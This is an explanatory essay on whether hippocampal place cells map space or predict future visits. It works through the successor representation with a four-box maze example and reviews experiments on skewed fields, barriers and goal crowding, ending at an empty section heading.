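# Do place cells map space or predict the future? What the dispute shows about identifying what a neural network's internal map is a map of

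## What are place cells, and why is it disputed what they map?

Place cells are neurons that fire mainly when an animal is in one part of its surroundings. They lie in the hippocampus, a curved structure deep in each half of the mammalian brain, and most of what neuroscientists know about them comes from rats. John O'Keefe, who discovered them at University College London, thought they made up a map of space. That view is still influential. The main rival view is that the cells map the places the animal can expect to visit next, given where it is now and how it usually moves. Recordings from a rat wandering around an open room fit both views, because a rat reaches nearby places sooner than distant ones.

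### The cells

A neuron fires when it sends a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, to the neurons it connects with. With a fine electrode next to a neuron, a researcher can count its spikes while the animal moves. A typical place cell almost never fires in most of a room but fires rapidly in one patch of floor, called its place field. Different cells have different fields, so the pattern of firing across many cells is a good guide to where the animal is. Matt Wilson and Bruce McNaughton recorded enough place cells at once to work out a rat's position from the spikes (Burgess, 2014, *The 2014 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine*).

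Signals run mostly one way through the hippocampus, from the dentate gyrus to the regions CA3 and then CA1. Most of the principal neurons active in CA3 and CA1 in any given environment are place cells. O'Keefe and Nadel (1979) described two main inputs to the hippocampus. One comes from the entorhinal cortex, a neighbouring area that collects information from many of the senses. The other comes from the brainstem and, in the rat, carries information about the animal's own movements. Both inputs matter to the dispute because a brain could use them to work out where things are or to learn what tends to follow what.

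Place fields are specific to an environment. When an experimenter moves the rat to a different room, a cell that fired by the door of the first room may stop firing, or fire at an unrelated spot. Neuroscientists call this remapping. They also use the word for a milder change, in which the fields stay where they were and only the firing rates change.

The entorhinal cortex also has spatial cells. May-Britt and Edvard Moser, working in Trondheim, found neurons there that fired at several places in a box, but a standard box had room for too few of these places to show a pattern. On a colleague's suggestion they tried larger boxes and found that each of these neurons, now called grid cells, fired at the corners of equilateral triangles that tiled the whole floor. A grid cell largely keeps its lattice from one environment to the next and only shifts it, whereas place cells may completely rearrange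 where they fire. Other cells, which James Ranck discovered, fire whenever the animal's head points in a certain direction, wherever the animal is. O'Keefe received half of the 2014 Nobel Prize and the Mosers received the other half, for what the citation called a positioning system in the brain.

### The cognitive map

O'Keefe found place cells without setting out to find a map. By Burgess's account, he favoured broad surveys of what neurons do while an animal behaves normally, and the first report on place cells reads like one. In *The hippocampus as a spatial map* (1971), O'Keefe and Dostrovsky put rats on a raised platform of 24 by 36 centimetres, with a white curtain round three sides, and recorded while the animals walked, ate, groomed, slept and sniffed at things the experimenters held out. They obtained 76 units (a unit is a train of spikes that appears to come from one neuron) from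 23 rats. Twenty-one units fired in relation to the rat's movements, 14 in relation to its arousal or attention, and two in relation to its expectations. The experimenters could not identify anything that another 31 responded to. The other eight fired solely or mostly when the rat was in a particular part of the platform and facing a particular way.

Eight cells out of 76 is weak evidence for a theory of what the hippocampus does, and these cells were stranger than textbook place cells. The clearest example fired only when the rat faced towards one end of the platform while a hand held it firmly by the shoulders, and it stopped firing when the lights went out. Burgess reports that O'Keefe was encouraged because the last seven cells he recorded were all place cells, which suggested that the electrodes had finally reached the right spot.

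O'Keefe and Dostrovsky also included prediction in their proposal. Cells for the rat's present orientation, together with a signal that the rat was moving or about to move, would tend to activate the cells for adjacent or subsequent orientations, so the map would "anticipate" what the rat was going to sense. Because a map of space is useful for prediction, evidence that the hippocampus helps an animal predict does not count against the spatial account unless it bears on what the map is a map of.

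O'Keefe and the psychologist Lynn Nadel developed the suggestion into a full theory in their 1978 book, *The Hippocampus as a Cognitive Map*. They defined the map of an environment as a set of place representations, which the brain connects by rules representing the distances and directions between the places. The map gives positions relative to the room, and the animal's body is one more object in the room. O'Keefe and Nadel illustrate this with two balls on a billiard table. As you walk round the table, the red ball passes from the left of the blue one to the right, but neither ball has moved relative to the table.

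O'Keefe and Nadel contrasted the map with two simpler ways of navigating, which were approaching a cue ("go to the light") and making a set movement ("turn right at the corner"). To tell whether a rat has learned a place or a movement, an experimenter can train it to find food in the right arm of a T-shaped maze, then move the starting arm to the opposite side of the crosspiece. A rat that learned the place now turns left, while a rat that learned to turn right goes to the wrong arm. On open mazes, normal rats began by learning the place, whereas rats with hippocampal damage never did. The theory also implied that the damage should sometimes help. In one task, a rat must keep running back into a compartment where it has recently had a shock. Normal rats hesitate to return to a dangerous place, and O'Keefe and Nadel found in their literature review that the damaged animals almost always learned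 this task faster.

O'Keefe and Nadel took the phrase "cognitive map" from the American psychologist Edward Tolman's 1948 article "Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men". Tolman was arguing against colleagues who thought of the brain as a telephone switchboard that connects each stimulus to a response. He proposed that the rat turns what it senses into a tentative map of routes and relationships, which determines what it does. How literally he meant this is disputed. Delmore (2024), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that the maps were metaphors, and sometimes actual diagrams, that a psychologist could use to depict the causes of behaviour. Tolman hardly mentioned them again in the remaining 12 years of his career, and critics at the time complained that he had left them vague. But he did write that "something like a field map of the environment" forms in the rat's brain. Delmore replies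 that Tolman's school used "field map" for a kind of diagram. This is only partly convincing, because a psychologist's diagram doesn't form in a rat's brain. On either reading, O'Keefe and Nadel went further than Tolman. They distinguished their maps from his as "existing within the brain, as we propose here", and identified the cells involved.

### Vehicle, content and target

Calling a group of neurons a map, in more than a loose sense, means calling it a structural representation. This is an internal state that represents something because relations among its parts match relations in that thing, and because the system uses the match. A street map of Turin works this way. Distances between its marks are proportional to distances between places in the city, and a visitor relies on that proportion to get to the station.

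Philosophers distinguish between a map's vehicle, content and target. For a paper map of Turin, the vehicle is the sheet with ink on it. The content is how the map depicts things as being, for instance with the station two kilometres from the river. The target is what the map is about, which is Turin. The difference between content and target is clearest when the map contains a mistake. If it shows a bridge that the city has since pulled down, it is still a map of Turin, though a slightly wrong one. It would not count as a perfect map of another town that still had such a bridge. A map can be wrong only because its target stays the same even when its content doesn't match the facts.

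In the hippocampus, the vehicle of the representation is a pattern of firing. Place cells with neighbouring fields need not be neighbours in the tissue, so the map must depend on a relation other than physical distance between cells. The obvious candidate is overlap in firing, which mirrors how close the cells' fields are on the floor. Two cells whose fields overlap often fire together, while two cells with fields at opposite ends of the room do not.

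Evidence also suggests that rats use the match. O'Keefe showed that distant cues around an environment control how the place fields are oriented within it. When he removed such cues, the orientation became unpredictable, but the cells still agreed with one another and with the rat's choices. This evidence is correlational. Damage to the hippocampus gives more direct evidence, much of it from the Morris water maze, a round tub of cloudy water with an escape platform just under the surface. In *Philosophical Dimensions of the Morris Water Maze*, Dopkins (2023) describes rats that at first cling to the wall and swim in circles, but by the eighth trial head straight for the platform from any starting point. O'Keefe reported in *Cognitive Maps, Time and Causality* (1994) that rats with hippocampal damage cannot learn to find the hidden platform but have no trouble finding a visible one.

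Dopkins lists other explanations of the normal rats' success, including that they follow a scent trail or that seeing a single landmark prompts them to head in a particular direction. The effect of hippocampal damage is evidence against these explanations only if such strategies depend on other parts of the brain, as O'Keefe and Nadel held. Even if the hippocampus contains a map and the rat steers by it, that doesn't establish what the map represents.

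### One pattern, two domains

In a simple example, a rat moves along a row of five floor tiles, A to E, stepping from tile to tile in either direction as it pleases. A place cell fires most on tile C, less on B and D, and least on A and E. Its firing falls off with distance from C, and equally with the number of steps the rat needs to reach C, because each tile of distance takes one step. A theorist who thinks the firing depends on distance and one who thinks it depends on how soon the rat is likely to be at C will therefore predict the same pattern of firing.

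The same point holds in real rooms, which have two dimensions. Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman (2017), in *The hippocampus as a predictive map*, worked out what place fields should look like if each cell's firing tracked expected future visits to one location, a quantity that comes from the successor representation in reinforcement learning. For an animal that wanders at random in an open room, the predicted fields "look essentially the same" as the classical ones, peaking in the middle and declining gradually all round. Yet Stachenfeld and colleagues conclude that place cells do not encode place as such.

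The disagreement is substantive because a map of the floor and a map of what comes next have different standards of accuracy. Suppose the rat on the five tiles runs only from A to E, and the experimenter carries it back to A after each run. Tiles B and D are still equally far from C, but the rat reaches C right after B, whereas from D it has to finish the run, be carried back and start again. If the cell for C comes to fire more on B than on D, the map has become less accurate about the floor but more accurate about what comes next.

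*A framework for uniting space and time in the mind and brain* (Houser, 2025) argues that the brain has no direct access to the spatial layout of the world and must itself operate in time, so it has to derive space from temporal experience. That may be right about how the map is made, but it does not follow that the map is a map of temporal experience. A surveyor can draw a plan of a town by pacing its streets one after another, and the result is a plan of the streets, not of the walk. O'Keefe and Nadel themselves held that the brain gets distances and directions from the animal's movements, and they did not think this undermined the claim that the map is spatial.

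### Target indeterminacy

Target indeterminacy occurs when the available facts do not single out one of several domains as a map's target. It has two forms, which call for different remedies. Suppose you find an unlabelled street plan that fits two towns equally well. The printer may have surveyed only one of them, and the label has come off. The plan then has a single target, which the printer's records would identify. Alternatively, the printer may have drawn one plan to serve both towns, and people in both have used it ever since with equal success. In that case, no record could show that the plan is of one town rather than the other. You might call it a map of both, but there is no single right town to find.

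If the problem with place cells is only evidential, experimenters have so far studied rats too often in situations where spatial layout and order of experience agree. They can address that with barriers, one-way tracks and tasks that have no spatial layout. The stronger form of the problem would survive every such experiment. A map that matches the structure of one domain also matches any other domain with the same structure, so the match alone can't determine which domain it maps. Something else must, such as the map's purpose or the history that produced it. If those facts are also the same for both domains, nothing determines which one the map represents.

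O'Keefe described a case that comes close to this. He suggested that the physical world might be something like a gigantic virtual reality machine, which feeds stimuli to the senses in an order that depends on how the organism moves. Such a world need not contain any places or space, yet a rat in it could have the same place cells and navigate just as well. Following Kant, O'Keefe concluded that the brain creates the spatial framework, which need only correspond reasonably well to whatever is out there. The example shows that a rat's place cells could perfectly match an apparent layout, and the rat could navigate flawlessly, even if there were no layout to map. It does not establish the stronger form of indeterminacy, because a philosopher who thinks that a map is about whatever in the outside world produced it will answer that this rat and a rat in real space have maps of different things,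 although neither rat could tell.

The same question arises for artificial neural networks, which learn from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Things that are close together in the world often occur close together in the data, so a map-like structure inside a trained network may match the world, the statistics of the training data, or both.

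## How does a predictive map differ from a map of space?

In the predictive account, a place cell's firing depends on expected future visits, while in the spatial account it depends on distance. We can calculate the firing under each account, and a maze of four boxes is enough to show where the results differ.

The predictive account uses a quantity called the successor representation (SR), which comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how a system can learn from rewards by trial and error. Dayan (1993) introduced it in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning* to help a learner generalise from one place to others. A learner that finds food in one place should probably think better of some other places too, and Dayan proposed those with similar successors, meaning places that tend to lead to the same future. Physical closeness can be a poor guide to which places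 these are. *Eigenoption Discovery through the Deep Successor Representation* (2017) gives the example of a spot that is close in a straight line but lies behind a wall, so that an agent can reach a more distant spot sooner. The SR treats the spot that is quicker to reach as more similar, because it defines similarity "in terms of time".

### States, habits and doors

Suppose four identical boxes stand in a square, numbered 1 to 4 clockwise, with a door between each pair of neighbours. Box 1 has doors to boxes 2 and 4, and box 3 is diagonally opposite. At each step the rat pushes one of the box's two doors at random. It goes through if the door opens and stays where it is if the door is locked. Duvelle, Grieves and colleagues (2021, *Hippocampal place cells encode global location but not connectivity*) built a maze like this for real rats and could lock its sprung doors from one side or both.

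In reinforcement learning, each box is called a state. For a room without boxes, Stachenfeld and colleagues divide the floor into a lattice of points and treat each point as a state. The policy is the rat's probability of taking each action in each state, which here is one half for each door. The policy and the doors determine the transition matrix T, a table whose entry T(s,s′) is the probability that a rat in state s will be in state s′ one step later. With every door open, the row for box 1 has one half for box 2, one half for box 4 and zero for the other two boxes. T doesn't show why a transition is rare. If a rat never goes from box 1 to box 2, the entry is zero whether the door is locked or the rat chooses not to use it.

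R(s) is the reward the rat can expect in state s. The discount factor, g, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much less a later reward counts than an earlier one. With g = 0.5, a reward one step away counts for half and a reward two steps away for a quarter. The value of a state, V(s), is the total discounted reward the rat can expect if it starts there and follows its policy.

### Counting future visits

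The SR applies the same discounting to visits. Stachenfeld and colleagues give the example of a person leaving work, whose hippocampus might represent that moment by what will probably follow: the commute, fetching the children from school and, later, being at home. Formally, M(s,s′) is the expected discounted number of visits to s′ for an animal that starts in s:

M(s,s′) = expected value of (n₀ + g·n₁ + g²·n₂ + …)

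Here n₀ is 1 if the animal is in s′ at the start and 0 if it isn't, n₁ is defined the same way for one step later, and so on.

With all four doors open, a rat that starts in box 1 is equally likely to be in box 2 or box 4 after one step, in box 1 or box 3 after two, and in box 2 or box 4 again after three. If g = 0.5, the entry for box 1 is therefore 1 + ½·¼ + ½·1/16 + …, or 1.17, where the first 1 counts the rat's presence there at step 0. Each neighbouring box gets ½·½ + ½·⅛ + …, or 0.33, and the opposite box gets ½·¼ + ½·1/16 + …, or 0.17.

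Matrix algebra does the same job for less regular mazes. Multiplying T by itself t times gives the probabilities for t steps ahead, so

M = I + gT + g²T² + g³T³ + … = (I − gT)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The series collapses because multiplying it by (I − gT) cancels every term except the first. The formula assumes that the rat's next move depends only on which box it is in, whatever route it took to get there.

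Each row of M adds up to 1/(1 − g), which is 2 in this example, because the rat is always in one of the boxes. Locking a door can only redistribute that total among them. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, note that multiplying a row by 1 − g turns it into probabilities. For box 1 these are 0.58 for the box itself, 0.17 for each neighbour and 0.08 for the opposite box. They are the chances of finding the rat in each box if you toss a coin before every step and end the walk at the first heads.

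The discount factor controls how far ahead the table reaches. At g = 0 only the rat's present box counts. At g = 0.9 the row for box 1 becomes 3.13 for the box itself, 2.37 for each neighbour and 2.13 for the opposite box, so the values for the four boxes are much more alike. A larger discount factor therefore produces a broader place field. Place fields in the rat get larger along the length of the hippocampus, and Stachenfeld and colleagues suggest that a range of discount factors might explain this. *Subicular spatial codes arise from predictive mapping* extends the idea to the subiculum, the main output of the hippocampus, and proposes that it predicts further ahead than CA1 does.

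How "predictive" the map is also depends on whether the definition counts the present visit. Stachenfeld and colleagues count the visit already under way at step 0, while Carvalho and colleagues start counting one step later. By the later count, with all doors open, the row for box 1 is 0.33 for the box itself, 0.67 for each neighbour and 0.33 for the opposite box. A place cell that followed this row would fire twice as fast in a neighbouring box as in its own, which is not how place cells behave. The original SR peaks at the cell's own place because it includes where the animal is as well as where it is going, and the present visit accounts for 1 of the 1.17 visits in the original figure. With a discount factor close to 1, the two ways of counting give nearly the same field.

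### What the table is good for

M makes values cheap to compute:

V(s) = Σ M(s,s′)R(s′)

The animal multiplies the reward in each state by the expected discounted visits to that state and adds up the results. If food worth 1 is in box 3 and there is nothing elsewhere, the value of box 1 is 0.17. If an experimenter moves the food to box 2, M stays the same, and the value of box 1 becomes 0.33 as soon as the rat knows where the food is. A learner that stored only the values would have to relearn them by trial and error, while one that stored T could work them out only by running through a great many possible futures. Stachenfeld and colleagues begin their case for M from M's compromise between these two approaches, since an animal whose food supply keeps moving can benefit from storing where it will go separately from what it will find there.

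The table is less helpful when the doors change. Suppose the food is in box 2 and someone locks the door between boxes 1 and 2. The value of box 1 falls to 0.04, but the rat's old table still gives 0.33, and the rat has to relearn M. The table also depends on the habits the rat had while learning it. Once the food moves, the rat starts to behave differently, so the old table's values are what Carvalho and colleagues call "a good first guess".

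Carvalho and colleagues distinguish a predictive model, which an agent can run forward to answer almost any question about the future, from a predictive representation, which stores the answers to certain questions in advance. T is a predictive model and M is a predictive representation. The rat can't learn from the entry of 0.17 for box 3 whether it will get there through box 2 or box 4, or when. T can be calculated from the complete table, since T = (I − M⁻¹)/g, but a rat in one box has only one row of the table active. So "predicting the future" here does not mean rehearsing a route. Place cells also fire in rapid sequences that run ahead of the animal, but Stachenfeld and colleagues treat those as a different kind of prediction from the one in their model, which is about average firing rates.

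### Learning it without a ruler

A rat can learn M without knowing T. It starts with a guess and corrects it after each move, a method called temporal difference learning. When the rat goes from state s to a next state u, the estimate for every state s′ changes as follows:

M(s,s′) ← M(s,s′) + η[1(s = s′) + g·M(u,s′) − M(s,s′)]

The term 1(s = s′) is 1 if s and s′ are the same state and 0 otherwise. The learning rate η controls the size of the correction, and Stachenfeld and colleagues usually set it to 0.1. The expression in brackets is the difference between what the rat now has reason to expect and what it expected before.

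The table starts as the identity matrix, so each state predicts only itself. Suppose the rat's first move is from box 1 to box 2. The entry M(1,2) rises from 0 to 0.1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.05. If the rat then goes through boxes 3 and 4 and back to box 1, its last move raises M(4,2) from 0 to 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.0025. Box 4 now begins to predict box 2, two doors away, although each correction compares only one moment with the next. With enough moves, the estimates settle close to the true values.

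This rule doesn't use distance or direction. *Equivalence of Personalized PageRank and Successor Representations* (Millidge, 2025) shows that essentially the same matrix underlies a method for ranking web pages, which have links but no spatial layout. The rule does need a signal that identifies the current state. In the spatial simulations the states are locations, so the theory assumes that some other process in the brain tells one location from another. This assumption doesn't presuppose a map, because four arbitrary labels would be enough to identify the four boxes.

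### Rows and columns

Stachenfeld and colleagues assign each place cell a state s′ and make its firing rate proportional to M(s,s′), where s is the rat's current state. Recording from all the cells while the rat is in box 1 gives a row of M, and recording from one cell while the rat visits every box gives a column, which is that cell's place field. With all doors open, a box's row and column are the same, because M(1,2) equals M(2,1). They differ if the rat moves in one direction more than the other.

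Comparing rows also gives a measure of how alike two places are in the hippocampus. In *Design Principles of the Hippocampal Cognitive Map*, an earlier presentation of the theory, Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman used the distance between two rows (the square root of the summed squared differences) as a stand-in for how far apart two places seem to the animal. They wanted to model the finding that people overestimate the distance between two locations when a state or country border runs between them. In their simulation, the distance between the rows for two points on either side of a barrier grew as the barrier became harder to cross. The four boxes behave the same way. With all doors open, the rows for boxes 1 and 2 are 1.20 apart, and those for the diagonal pair, 1 and 3, are 1.41 apart. Locking the door between 1 and 2 increases the distance between their rows to 2.06, which is now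 greater than the diagonal pair's 1.77.

### Two spatial models

Stachenfeld and colleagues compare their model with two others, neither of which refers to the future. In the straight-line model, a cell's firing falls off along a bell curve with straight-line distance from the centre of its field. This is the usual description of place fields in open rooms. In the path-length model, the distance is instead the length of the shortest path from the centre, going round any obstacles.

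The path-length model comes from Gustafson and Daw (2011), in *Grid Cells, Place Cells, and Geodesic Generalization for Spatial Reinforcement Learning*. They simulated agents that learned to find a goal in small mazes, using place cells as the input for estimating the value of each location. Fields based on straight-line distance made learning faster in simple mazes. In mazes with narrow halls or openings, they did worse than a table with a separate entry for every location, because a reward on one side of a wall also raised the estimated value of the other side. To fix this, Gustafson and Daw looked for new coordinates for each maze in which straight-line distances approximated path lengths in the real maze, and drew bell-shaped fields in those coordinates. In the original maze, these fields bend along the corridors and mostly don't cross walls, and agents using them could learn again.

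Walls are part of the layout of a place, so a map that reflects them can still be a map of space. A place field that stops at a wall is therefore evidence against the straight-line model, but it does not favour the predictive model over the path-length one.

### Locking the doors

The table below gives the results for a rat in box 1, with g = 0.5 throughout. In the last row, all the doors are open, but the rat chooses the clockwise door nine times out of ten.

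| Rat in box 1 | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 | Box 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance in box widths, whatever the doors | 0 | 1 | 1.41 | 1 |
| Shortest path in doors, all open | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Shortest path in doors, door 1–2 locked | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| M, all doors open | 1.17 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| M, door 1–2 locked | 1.46 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| M, doors open clockwise only | 1.35 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
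| M, all doors open, clockwise habit | 1.10 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.16 |

Locking the door between boxes 1 and 2 doesn't move either box, so the straight-line model predicts that the cell for box 2 will fire just as much as before when the rat is in box 1. The path-length model predicts less firing, because the way round is now three doors long. The predictive model also predicts less, with a drop of about nine-tenths, from 0.33 to 0.04. The path-length and predictive models differ on the other boxes. Boxes 3 and 4 are still two doors and one door away, so the path-length model predicts no change there. In the predictive model, M falls for box 3, because one of the two short routes to it has gone, and rises for box 4 and for box 1 itself, where the rat now stays put after half its pushes. The effects fade with distance from the lock. For a rat in box 4, no entry changes by more than 0.06.

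Some of these changes occur only if the rat keeps pushing the locked door. A rat that gives up on that door always leaves boxes 1 and 2 through the open door in each. Its row for box 1 is then 1.16 for the box itself, 0.04 for box 2, 0.18 for box 3 and 0.62 for box 4. The rise in box 1 and the fall in box 3 have disappeared, and the value for box 4 is nearly double that in the open maze. Only the drop across the locked door is the same for both rats. An experimenter therefore needs to know both which doors are locked and how the animal behaves to work out what the predictive model implies for a given maze.

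When every door opens clockwise only, the rat in box 1 can enter box 2 but cannot go back to box 4. Boxes 2 and 4 are equally far from box 1, yet M is 0.45 for box 2 and 0.05 for box 4. The rows and columns of M now differ too. When the rat is in box 1, the cell for box 2 fires nine times as much as the cell for box 4, so the activity of the whole population leans forward, towards where the rat is going. The cell for box 1 fires at 0.45 when the rat is in box 4 and at 0.05 when it is in box 2. Its field leans backward, towards where the rat comes from, because a cell that anticipates a place has to start firing before the animal gets there.

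Path length, as Stachenfeld and colleagues use it, is the same in both directions, so it cannot produce this asymmetry. The path-length model could be amended to count only the steps that the doors allow. From box 1, boxes 2, 3 and 4 would then be one, two and three steps away, the same order that M gives. Gustafson and Daw define path length as the number of steps needed to get from one state to another, which allows this amendment, but their simulated fields could not show the asymmetry because distances between points on a plane are the same in both directions. Changing the rat's habit without changing the doors is a better way to separate the amended model from the predictive one. When the rat goes clockwise through open doors nine times out of ten, path lengths stay the same in both directions, but M changes from 0.33 for each neighbour to 0.51 for one and 0.16 for the other.

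Carvalho and colleagues give a similar example in a larger maze. When the agent follows a random policy from its starting state, its expected discounted number of visits to a certain state on the way to the goal is 0.16. When it instead takes the shortest path to the goal, that number is 0.66, and the number for any state off the path is zero.

### When the accounts agree

The spatial and predictive accounts predict the same firing whenever M(s,s′) depends only on the distance between s and s′ and falls as that distance grows. This is very nearly true when a rat wanders aimlessly in an open room. *Place Cells as Multi-Scale Position Embeddings* (2025) treats a random walk with very small steps as heat spreading through the floor. On open ground, the probability distribution of the rat's position after a time t is a bell curve centred on its starting point, with a width proportional to the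 square root of t. M adds up these curves for all future times, giving less weight to later ones. Since all the curves have the same centre and fall with distance, so does their sum. The sum is not exactly a bell curve, but neither account fixes the width of a place field in advance, and a noisy recording is unlikely to reveal the difference.

Where there are walls, diffusion over short times still follows path length. Over longer times, it also depends on the number of routes between two places and how the whole environment is connected. The predictive model should therefore be close to the path-length model when the discount factor is small and the animal has no preferred direction, and diverge from it as the discount factor grows. *Human hippocampal and entorhinal neurons encode the temporal structure of experience* uses this difference in an experiment with pictures instead of locations.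 The pictures form a pyramid-shaped network, and the researchers compared neural responses with three templates, for straight-line distance, shortest path and the SR. A random walk through the network tends to bring the inner pictures closer together in time than the outer ones, and only the SR template includes this effect.

The distance from one place to another is the same as the distance back, so no function of distance can reproduce M if M(s,s′) differs from M(s′,s). One-way doors and one-way habits both create this asymmetry. The locked door leaves M symmetric, because a rat in box 2 can expect to visit box 1 exactly as often as a rat in box 1 can expect to visit box 2, but M still no longer follows straight-line distance. Uneven habits also make M depart from distance. For example, an animal that lingers near food will have more future visits there than distance alone would suggest.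 In Stachenfeld and colleagues' model, the food itself has no direct effect, so place fields should change only gradually, as the animal adjusts its behaviour and learns from the result.

A spatial account can take forms other than the straight-line and path-length models. Duvelle and colleagues describe a model in which place cells receive input from neurons that respond to boundaries. Under that model, adding a wall to a room will also change nearby place fields, because there is a new boundary to respond to, whether or not the animal's future has changed. A new wall is therefore a poor test of the predictive account, since it alters the layout, the available routes and usually the animal's behaviour at once. Locking a door that looks and feels the same when unlocked changes the routes but not the layout, so it is a better test, provided that the experimenter can also compare periods in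 which the rat behaves in the same way.

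## Which recordings favour the predictive account?

Several findings that support the predictive map predate 2017, when Stachenfeld and colleagues proposed it. Place fields skew backward on tracks, change near a barrier and cluster around a hidden platform. The experimenters were not trying to distinguish the effects of distance from those of expected future visits. A map of space might have produced the same data if reward, running speed or nearby walls also affected its cells, and most of the later evidence could be explained in the same way.

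### Skewed fields on a track

In the four-box maze, a rat that could only go clockwise had place fields skewed towards where it had come from. Real place fields show a similar skew. Mehta, Quirk and Wilson (2000), in *Experience-Dependent Asymmetric Shape of Hippocampal Receptive Fields*, recorded 173 place fields in CA1 while three rats ran back and forth between two goals. Most of the cells fired in only one running direction. In 73% of the fields, the cell fired weakly as the rat entered and strongly as it left. On average, the cells fired 35% faster during the second half of their spikes than during the first half.

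The fields had no significant average skew on the rats' first lap but were clearly skewed by the third. By the seventeenth lap, the centre of the average field had moved back by 8.2 cm, and the field had widened from 40 to 48 cm. Twenty cells also had fields on a second track. These fields were more symmetric again when the rat started running there, so the skew depended on experience of that track and not just on elapsed time.

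The straight-line and path-length models both predict symmetric fields that stay the same from lap to lap, because the track does not change. Adding walls or speed to a spatial map does not help much, because the walls stayed where they were and Mehta and colleagues found no systematic change in the rats' running speed within the fields.

The SR predicts a backward lean, but it does not fit this experiment neatly. These rats ran in both directions. In *Rapid learning of predictive maps with STDP and theta phase precession*, George, de Cothi and colleagues (2023) simulated an agent learning the SR on a track. The matrix was lopsided when the agent always ran the same way round a loop, but symmetric when it turned round at each end of a straight track. The SR therefore gives skewed fields in rats that run both ways only if "here, heading left" and "here, heading right" count as different states.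 This extra assumption is reasonable for cells that fire in only one direction. The skew also developed afresh each day on tracks the rats already knew, whereas a rat that had learned M should start the next day with fields that already lean, unless M fades overnight.

Mehta and colleagues proposed an explanation based on individual connections between neurons. A connection gets stronger if the first neuron fires shortly before the second, and weaker if the order is reversed. As a rat repeats its run, a CA1 cell therefore comes to respond more to CA3 cells whose fields the rat crosses earlier, and its own field spreads backward. A map of space with connections like these would become skewed even if nothing in the brain calculated expected visits.

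George and colleagues showed that such a rule can come close to learning the SR. Their simulation included the known tendency of place cells to fire a little earlier in each successive cycle of a brain rhythm as the rat crosses the field. This compresses the order of places along a route into a fraction of a second, short enough to affect the connections between cells. On the one-way loop, the connections learned this way explained 87% of the variance in the SR matrix, compared with 63% without the precise timing. The local rule is therefore also a candidate for how a brain might learn the SR. But it makes skewed fields weaker evidence for a system that exists to make predictions, because the rule would produce the skew whether or not the system had that purpose.

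Later recordings support the backward shift better than the change in shape. *Functional Differences in the Backward Shifts of CA1 and CA3 Place Fields* reports that CA1 fields moved backward in both familiar and new environments, but that their skew rarely changed significantly with experience. *CA1 pyramidal cells have diverse biophysical properties*, a review, cites a study that found the opposite change in shape, with fields starting out skewed forward and becoming symmetric. CA3 fields also move less than CA1 fields in familiar environments. *Impact of symmetry in local learning rules on predictive neural representations* reproduces that difference using a form of the SR whose learning rule ignores the order of events. If the SR can account for both fields that shift and fields that don't, finding either kind is weaker evidence for it.

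### Barriers and detours

Alvernhe, Save and Poucet (2011) blocked the shortest route to a goal with a transparent barrier, so their rats had to take a detour. Place cells with fields within about 30 to 40 cm of the barrier often remapped, while those with fields farther away mostly did not. The SR predicts this pattern, because closing a route changes expected visits most for places near the closure. The result counts against the straight-line model, because the barrier did not change the straight-line distance between any two places.

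Changes in firing near a new wall do not count against the path-length or boundary models, which also predict them. Making the barrier transparent reduces the visual change, but a rat can still feel the barrier. Muller and Kubie (1987) found that a barrier across a place field nearly always reduced the cell's firing, whereas the barrier's low base alone, which did not block the rat's way, had no such effect. This suggests that blocking the rat's way mattered more than adding a new object. But an upright wall is also a boundary, so the boundary model could also explain the result.

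Remapping can also outlast the change in behaviour that should explain it. In *Hippocampal place cell remapping occurs with memory storage of aversive experiences*, researchers taught 14 rats to prefer a short path to food over a long one, then gave them a mild shock on the short path until they avoided it. They compared the same place cells before the shock and after the avoidance had worn off, by which time a map of expected visits should have gone much of the way back to its earlier state. Yet cells had remapped more in rats that remembered the shock than in rats given an amnesia-inducing drug, and the shock caused significantly more remapping than a harmless barrier did. Neither distance nor expected visits explains why a remembered shock should cause more remapping than a barrier.

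### Crowding at a hidden platform

Hollup and colleagues (2001) trained rats to find a hidden platform in a ring-shaped version of the water maze. More than twice as many place cells fired most strongly around the platform as in equally large stretches elsewhere, even on trials when the rats could not climb onto it. Rats whose platform had kept moving during training showed no such crowding. A map that covers the floor evenly does not predict this result. Neither speed nor boundaries explains the crowding well, because it was unrelated to how fast or in which direction the rats swam, and it occurred at the platform wherever the platform was in the room.

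The SR predicts more activity near a goal because animals spend time there, but the mechanism it proposes turned out to be wrong. In Stachenfeld and colleagues' model each location has one cell, so more cells can be active at the platform only if fields centred nearby spread into it. In the four-box example, suppose box 3 contains food, and a rat there stays put on eight steps out of ten and otherwise leaves through either door. From boxes 2 and 4 it goes to box 3 nine times out of ten, and from box 1 it is equally likely to go either way. With g = 0.5, the cell for box 3 now fires at 1.81 in its own box, 0.83 in the neighbouring boxes and 0.42 in the opposite one, compared with 1.17, 0.33 and 0.17 when the rat wandered at random. Activity in the neighbouring boxes has risen from 29% to 46% of the peak, so the field is wider as well as stronger.

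Fields near the platform should therefore have been larger. According to Moser and Paulsen, who reviewed the water-maze experiment, the shape of the fields did not depend on the rats' training. The rats had more fields at the goal, but those fields were not larger.

Kuniyoshi and Yamazaki (2026), in *A predictive map learned from diverse entorhinal inputs*, trace the problem to the assumption that place fields start out evenly spread and stay that way. Their model builds its place cells from several kinds of input before it learns any predictions, and it reproduces crowding near a reward when some of those inputs respond just before or just after the reward. *Lateral entorhinal cortex subpopulations represent experiential epochs surrounding reward* describes such inputs from part of the entorhinal cortex, where some cells signal the approach to a goal, the reward itself or the departure,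 largely regardless of where the animal is. But a spatial map could receive the same signals and give more cells to the places where they arrive, so crowding is not evidence for either account once both include this input.

Place fields do not always cluster around a goal, either. *Spatial Learning Drives Rapid Goal Representation in Hippocampal Ripples* reports no accumulation of place fields, although the rats learned each new goal within about six trials. In *Insensitivity of Place Cells to the Value of Spatial Goals*, rats strongly preferred the more valuable of two goals, but their place cells did not respond to the difference in value. This result is awkward for the view that reward modulates a spatial map, and also for the SR, because an animal that prefers one goal can expect to visit it more often.

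### Reward cells that fire earlier

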